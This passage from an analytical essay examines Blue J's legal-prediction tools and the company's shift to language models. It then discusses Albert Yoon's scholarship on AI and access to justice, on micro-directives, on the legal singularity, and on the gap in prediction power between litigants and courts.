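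Selection can also hide the most important facts. If a certain kind of contract always protected the taxpayer, the IRS would stop litigating cases that involved one. The contract would then rarely appear in the data, so the model couldn't estimate how much it mattered. Abrams and Yoon avoided a similar problem in Las Vegas because the public defender's office assigned its cases at random, but tax disputes don't reach judges at random.

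Changes in the law are another problem. Predictions from a model trained on rulings since 1949 depend on courts still weighing the facts more or less as they used to, and a new statute or leading decision can make old cases misleading. Griffin and Alarie say when a court rules against the model's prediction, staff check whether the case is an outlier or a sign that the law has shifted. This check is sensible, but it detects a shift only after a prediction has failed.

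Holding back a random selection of old cases doesn't test for this, because the model has trained on other cases from the same years. A stricter test is to predict each decision using only information available before it. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) did this for US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, using a model that changed over time, and compared its results with those of simple baseline guesses.

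No outside researchers appear to have published a test of Blue J's predictor. The nearest evidence comes from a similar method applied to disputes between landlords and tenants. *JusticeBot* (2023) describes earlier work in which the same researchers coded the facts of such cases by hand and trained a model on them. The model had difficulty predicting new cases. The paper also mentions a model that predicted with high accuracy whether someone was an employee or a contractor. These results suggest that a method that works on one legal question may not work on another.

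### The turn to large language models

In January 2022 Griffin and Alarie still maintained that language models could not match trained people at reading a decision closely. A year later, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Alarie wrote a column with help from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and called the promise of large language models "tremendous". Blue J launched a tax product built on a large language model in 2023 and later made it its flagship, according to *AI tax firm Blue J’s valuation jumps past $1B with new investment* (Balakrishnan, 2026).

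Research tools of this kind typically search a library of statutes, rulings and official guidance for passages relevant to the user's question. A language model then drafts an answer from those passages, ideally with references the user can check.

For Cross Refined Coal, the old predictor gave an outcome and a percentage. A research tool would explain what makes a partnership genuine, cite the appeals court's decision and, if it worked well, note that another federal court had taken a stricter view of a similar tax credit. It could also answer questions that nobody litigates, such as when a form is due, whereas the predictor needed a large set of hand-coded past rulings for every new question. This broader coverage probably explains much of the new product's commercial appeal.

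A drafted answer is harder to score than a prediction, which can be checked against the court's ruling. An answer of several paragraphs can miss a source, misread one or rely on a repealed provision and still sound convincing. If it says that a taxpayer will "probably" win, the word may not reflect how often similar taxpayers have won. The old 90% figure therefore doesn't measure the new product's accuracy.

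### The company in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Blue J announced a US$176 million Series E funding round led by the investment firm JMI Equity. Balakrishnan reports that the round valued the company at more than US$700 million, up from roughly US$300 million in August 2025. Part of the money bought out long-standing shareholders, but Alarie did not tell Riehl how much.

Blue J had about 2,500 customers at the time of the 2025 round and now has 6,500. The company says its revenue has grown 529% in three years, and Alarie puts current revenue in the "mid eight-figures". These numbers are good evidence that tax professionals find the product useful, but not that its answers are correct.

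The company plans to spend the new money on a UK office and on Workflows, a set of tools that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The tools are meant to draft memos and client letters, reply to tax authorities and analyse trust agreements. Alarie wants them to cover almost any routine work product of a tax professional by the end of 2027. Competition is also growing. Thomson Reuters, a much larger Toronto company, announced an update to its own tax AI in late October.

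Blue J is also trying to reach users through other firms. In October it agreed to integrate its product into the AI platform of Legora, a Swedish legal technology company. In November it announced a multi-year agreement with the accounting firm Deloitte Canada to supply AI tax research across Canada, according to *Blue J and Deloitte Canada Expand Collaboration* (Bramwell, 2026).

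## Yoon's writing on AI, lawyers and courts

Yoon's 2023 CV lists eleven titles under law and technology. He wrote only two of them alone, and these are the best guide to his own views. In the first, from 2016, he links technology to wider access to lawyers, but in the second, from 2023, he warns that access to justice will get worse unless courts change. He wrote most of the others with Alarie and Niblett, and some of these make bolder claims about how machines could change the law itself. None of the eleven is about catastrophic AI risk or AI alignment.

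### Cheaper lawyers

*The Post-Modern Lawyer: Technology and the Democratization of Legal Representation* appeared in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in 2016. Yoon's CV also calls it "Cognitive Computing and the Future of the Legal Profession", which was probably an earlier title.

Democratizing legal representation means making lawyers available to people who now go without them. In roughly three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts, at least one side has no lawyer (Engstrom 2023, *Civil Justice at the Crossroads*). Yoon had studied the problem in Canada, working with Trebilcock on people's legal needs and with Jamie Baxter on the geography of access to justice. The hope is that if software does part of the work, lawyers will need fewer hours for each client and can charge less.

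In *How artificial intelligence will affect the practice of law* (2018), Alarie, Niblett and Yoon expected AI to bring clearer law, more efficient dispute resolution and better access to justice in the short run. Software was already taking on tasks that had depended on expert judgment, such as predicting rulings, but they thought it would strengthen lawyers by letting them work faster and cover more areas of law. They found the longer-term effects difficult to predict.

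They also expected trouble for firms that bill by the hour and earn much of their money from junior lawyers' time. Suppose a junior lawyer spends ten hours on a research memo at $300 an hour, and software cuts the work to two hours. The firm's bill to the client falls from $3,000 to $600. The firm therefore has a reason to raise its rate, switch to a fixed fee or find more to do on the case. How much the client saves depends on what the firm chooses and on whether rivals undercut it.

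The two hours must also include checking. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the more lawyers rely on AI, the more they must verify by hand, because they must be honest with courts and the software can give wrong answers that sound certain. He concludes that the net gain is often negligible. He is right when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it, such as when a lawyer must be sure that no contrary ruling exists. His argument is less convincing for a memo that cites four cases, because a lawyer can read them in an hour. Blue J's growth suggests that many tax professionals do save time after checking, although customers who skipped the checking would be just as satisfied.

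Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) also doubt that AI will automatically make legal services cheaper, partly because litigation is a contest. If both sides can write twice as many motions for the same money, both may do so, and neither client's bill falls. This objection is harder to answer than Yuvaraj's because it would hold even if the software never made a mistake. It applies much less to a will or a tax return, where nobody is trying to outdo the client's lawyer.

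In 2010 Ontario raised the limit on claims in its small claims court from $10,000 to $25,000, which should have given more people access to a cheap, simple court. Niblett and Yoon found in 2017 that people from richer neighbourhoods then used the court more, while people from poorer ones used it less. A reform that makes going to court cheaper can therefore mainly help people who were already better placed to do so.

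Paul Gowder makes a similar point about software in an article summarised by Stern (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence, Technology, and the Law*. Landlords, banks and others who are often in court tend to gain most when legal work gets cheaper. Gowder would rather use automation to do things that no individual client could. For example, customers of an internet provider could agree to cancel unless it stopped selling their data, and software would carry out the threat only once a million had signed up. This idea is more radical than making lawyers cheaper, and it does not depend on firms passing on their savings.

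In *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, published ten years after *The Post-Modern Lawyer*, Tashea (2026) reviewed work on tools meant to widen access to justice and still found few rigorous tests of whether they do.

### Law specified in advance

Alarie, Niblett and Yoon also considered how prediction could change the form of the law. For example, a rule might set a speed limit of 80 km/h on a country road. Drivers know exactly what is allowed, but the limit is too low for a clear, empty road and too high for fog. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", suits any weather, but a driver may not learn what was reasonable until a judge decides after a crash.

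A machine that could predict what a judge would call reasonable might offer the advantages of both rules and standards. For example, a car's display could show a speed limit of 95 on a dry afternoon and 50 in fog, and a driver who obeyed it would be within the law. Legal scholars call such an instruction a micro-directive. In "Law in the Future" (2016), Alarie, Niblett and Yoon expected micro-directives to be one of the ways AI would change how people make, learn and follow the law.

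Their prize-winning paper "Regulation by Machine", also from 2016, applies the idea to government. According to *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017), a report on a talk by Alarie, the paper examines how machine learning could improve the regulation of people, and calls this a promising approach that scholars had under-appreciated. Legal scholars had mostly asked how to regulate automated systems.

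In York University's *Regulation by Machine*, Alarie begins his case for it with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that law is "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a machine that predicts rulings more accurately also describes the law more accurately. The remark suits a client, who mainly wants to know what will happen. But a regulator also has to decide what should happen, and a forecast of how judges will rule doesn't show whether they are right. If courts have been too lenient with careless drivers, a display trained on their rulings will be too lenient as well.

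Stern reports an objection from Brian Sheppard, who imagines a system that uses machine learning to issue each person with individual rules. The rules would come from statistical patterns, so they might not form a coherent whole, and nobody could explain to a driver why the speed limit was 50. A person who cannot learn the reason for a rule can hardly challenge it. Sheppard adds that such a machine would pursue the goal it had been given but could not assess whether that goal was still a good one.

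Mireille Hildebrandt, writing in the same journal issue, distinguishes legal judgment from a mathematical simulation of it. She argues that something is law partly because people can contest how it applies to them, and a correct forecast does not give them that chance. She also warns that experts who leave decisions to software will gradually lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

Stern supplies part of a fair reply. Officials already issue many decisions with hardly any explanation, and few people challenge them. A machine's unexplained answer may be no worse than a curt letter from a benefits office. And "drive reasonably" gives a driver no usable guidance until someone has applied it. But people can usually appeal against the letter, at least in principle. Micro-directives would be much easier to defend if a driver could ask a judge to overrule the display, though every such right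 of appeal brings back some of the uncertainty the display was meant to remove.

### How far Yoon shares the idea of a legal singularity

Alarie's version of this thinking is the most ambitious. He introduced the legal singularity in a 2016 article and developed it in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*, with Abdi Aidid, a Toronto law professor who had also worked at Blue J. The legal singularity is a future in which AI makes the law functionally complete, so that people can know their legal position at once. People might still dispute the facts, but once they agreed on them, the legal result would rarely be in doubt. Engstrom describes a stronger version, in which machines perfectly predict the outcome of every case before anyone files it. That would require predicting how a court will resolve disputed facts, such as which of two witnesses a jury will believe.

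Yoon has co-written one favorable forecast of the legal singularity, "Law in the Future," with Alarie and Niblett. Its summary ends with a "short and positive preview" of a world of self-driving law, legal singularity and the democratization of the law. But the paper is only six pages long, and its three themes match three articles in the same volume of the journal. Niblett wrote about self-driving laws with Anthony Casey, Alarie about the singularity, and Yoon about democratizing legal representation. The paper looks like a joint introduction that mentions each author's theme, so it is weak evidence that Yoon himself expects the singularity.

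Yoon's later work suggests a move away from the idea of a legal singularity. The 2018 article's caution about the long term fits poorly with a confident forecast that the law will become complete. His 2023 chapter on the courts assumes that judges will continue to decide contested cases, and it appeared in a book that Engstrom presents as an "antidote" to speculation about robot judges and the singularity. None of the works that Yoon lists as his alone is about the singularity.

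The critics mostly doubt that prediction can do so much. Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell, again in Stern's account, examined a well-known 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from text. The program used the court's own description of the facts, which judges had written while explaining their decision. The study also left out cases that failed on largely procedural grounds, which helps explain why facts seemed to matter more than law. A program that associates the word "son" with successful claims may also favour cases about sons over cases about daughters.

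The first of these problems also affected Blue J's predictor, which learned from facts in published rulings. Better data could reduce all three problems, so they don't rule out the singularity, but they do mean that high accuracy on past cases can be a poor sign of progress towards it.

More fundamentally, prediction needs new rulings. If everyone knew in advance how courts would rule, people would stop litigating the questions the machine could answer, and it would have no new decisions to learn from. Its standard for "reasonable" driving would stay fixed while cars and roads changed. Its designers could train it on accidents instead of rulings, but the result would be traffic policy rather than a prediction of what courts would decide, and someone would have to decide how many minutes of delay a prevented injury is worth.

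Deakin and Markou (2021), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, place the idea within a wider belief that law, politics and the economy must adapt to digital government or die. They note that legal technology companies are already profiting from this belief. Alarie and Yoon's company sold predictions, which is a reason to examine their forecasts closely, Alarie's more than Yoon's, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

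### When litigants predict better than judges

The most detailed argument Yoon makes on his own is in "Technological Challenges Facing the Judiciary", a chapter in Engstrom's *Legal Tech and the Future of Civil Justice*. He divides the history of legal practice into analog, digital and computational stages, which run roughly from printed books to searchable databases to programs that analyse the law as data. Lawyers have moved through these stages more slowly than other highly skilled workers, but Yoon calls them "downright speedy" compared with courts.

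Courts produce huge amounts of data but restrict access to it. Private firms are willing to pay to collect the data and build their own tools because their clients benefit. Yoon predicts that richer litigants will therefore increase their advantage over both their opponents and judges, who will struggle to decide cases efficiently.

An example from the economics of settlement shows how the first of these gaps could do harm. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord for $100,000 after a fall, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The landlord's insurer has data on thousands of similar claims and correctly puts the tenant's chance of winning at 70%. The tenant's lawyer has little information and guesses 40%. The tenant therefore expects to net $30,000 from a trial ($40,000 less costs) and will accept anything above that. The insurer expects a trial to cost it $80,000 ($70,000 plus costs) and would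 pay up to that amount to settle. It offers $35,000 and the tenant accepts. With the insurer's forecast, the tenant would have held out for at least $60,000.

No judge would notice this because the case never reaches judgment. It is also plausible, since Engstrom describes a prediction tool, Colossus, that the largest US casualty insurers use to inform tens of thousands of settlements a year.

Better forecasts could also affect the law itself. Yoon's chapter refers to Marc Galanter, who argued in 1974 that parties who are often in court can settle the cases likely to set a precedent against them and fight the ones likely to set one in their favor. More accurate predictions would make that strategy easier. Judges would then see a selection of cases that one side had chosen, and would have no data on the cases that had been settled.

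Yoon also discusses litigation as an arms race. His argument resembles that of Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, and is in some tension with the hopes he had in 2016. A tool that cuts the cost of a filing helps a poor litigant who could not otherwise file. It also helps a rich opponent file more, and a judge without similar tools must read everything.

He proposes that courts build a proper system for making their data public, and that judges be willing to use data analysis in their own decisions, on matters of substance as well as procedure. Using data analysis this way would require courts to develop technical skills that most lack. In his survey with Posner, most judges said they already do extra research when one side has a weak lawyer. Good tools would let them do more of this research in less time.

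The first proposal would make the most difference in areas such as tax, where judges decide many similar cases in writing. It would help the tenant less. In another chapter of the book, Nora Freeman Engstrom and David Freeman Engstrom argue that large companies owe much of their advantage to records of confidential settlements, which do not appear in court files. Publishing every ruling would not make the insurer's private data public, so Yoon's remedy addresses only part of the inequality he describes.

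It would also be hard to carry out. The United States has about 14,000 federal, state and local court jurisdictions, and their computer systems often cannot exchange data. Michigan's chief justice explains in the same book that elected local clerks control many of the records there. Opening up the data would take thousands of separate decisions, many of them by people with small budgets and little to gain. Free data would also benefit companies that sell legal analysis, including Blue J, so Yoon has a commercial interest in his proposal.

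Judges have their own reasons to resist, and Yoon discusses their heavy caseloads, their dislike of public scrutiny and the risk to their lives. A public database that shows how each judge rules can reveal bias, but it can also help an angry litigant find a target. The chapter also discusses France, which in 2019 made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide. The ban protects individual judges but makes it harder for outsiders to discover that one is far harsher than another. Courts could reduce the danger by publishing rulings in full while keeping judges' home addresses and other personal details private.

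Charlotte Alexander, another contributor, worries that prediction tools will steer lawyers away from unusual claims, so that the law stops developing. The proposal that judges should use data in their decisions adds another risk, because judges who consult a model trained on past rulings could repeat old mistakes with more confidence. This risk is smaller when a judge uses data to manage a calendar or to check whether a sentence is far out of line with similar ones, and greatest when a judge uses a forecast to help decide who should win.

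Yoon and Alarie may have addressed the private side of the same problem in "AI and Private Ordering", which Yoon listed as forthcoming in April 2023. Private ordering means that people settle their affairs by agreement, without waiting for a court. Better forecasts should make agreements easier to reach, but as the tenant's case shows, an agreement may not be fair if only one side has the forecast.

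Yoon's claim that courts lag behind lawyers still seems broadly right for the United States. In Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026), litigators said that many firms now use AI but courts have been slow to adopt it. One said that individual judges and clerks still manage their cases much as they did decades ago. These are lawyers' impressions, and lawyers may not know about some of the ways judges use AI. Ferrari (2026) describes courts in Brazil, China and the United States as quietly bringing AI into their work. If that continues, judges may catch up with lawyers in speed without releasing any more of the data that Yoon wants them to make public.
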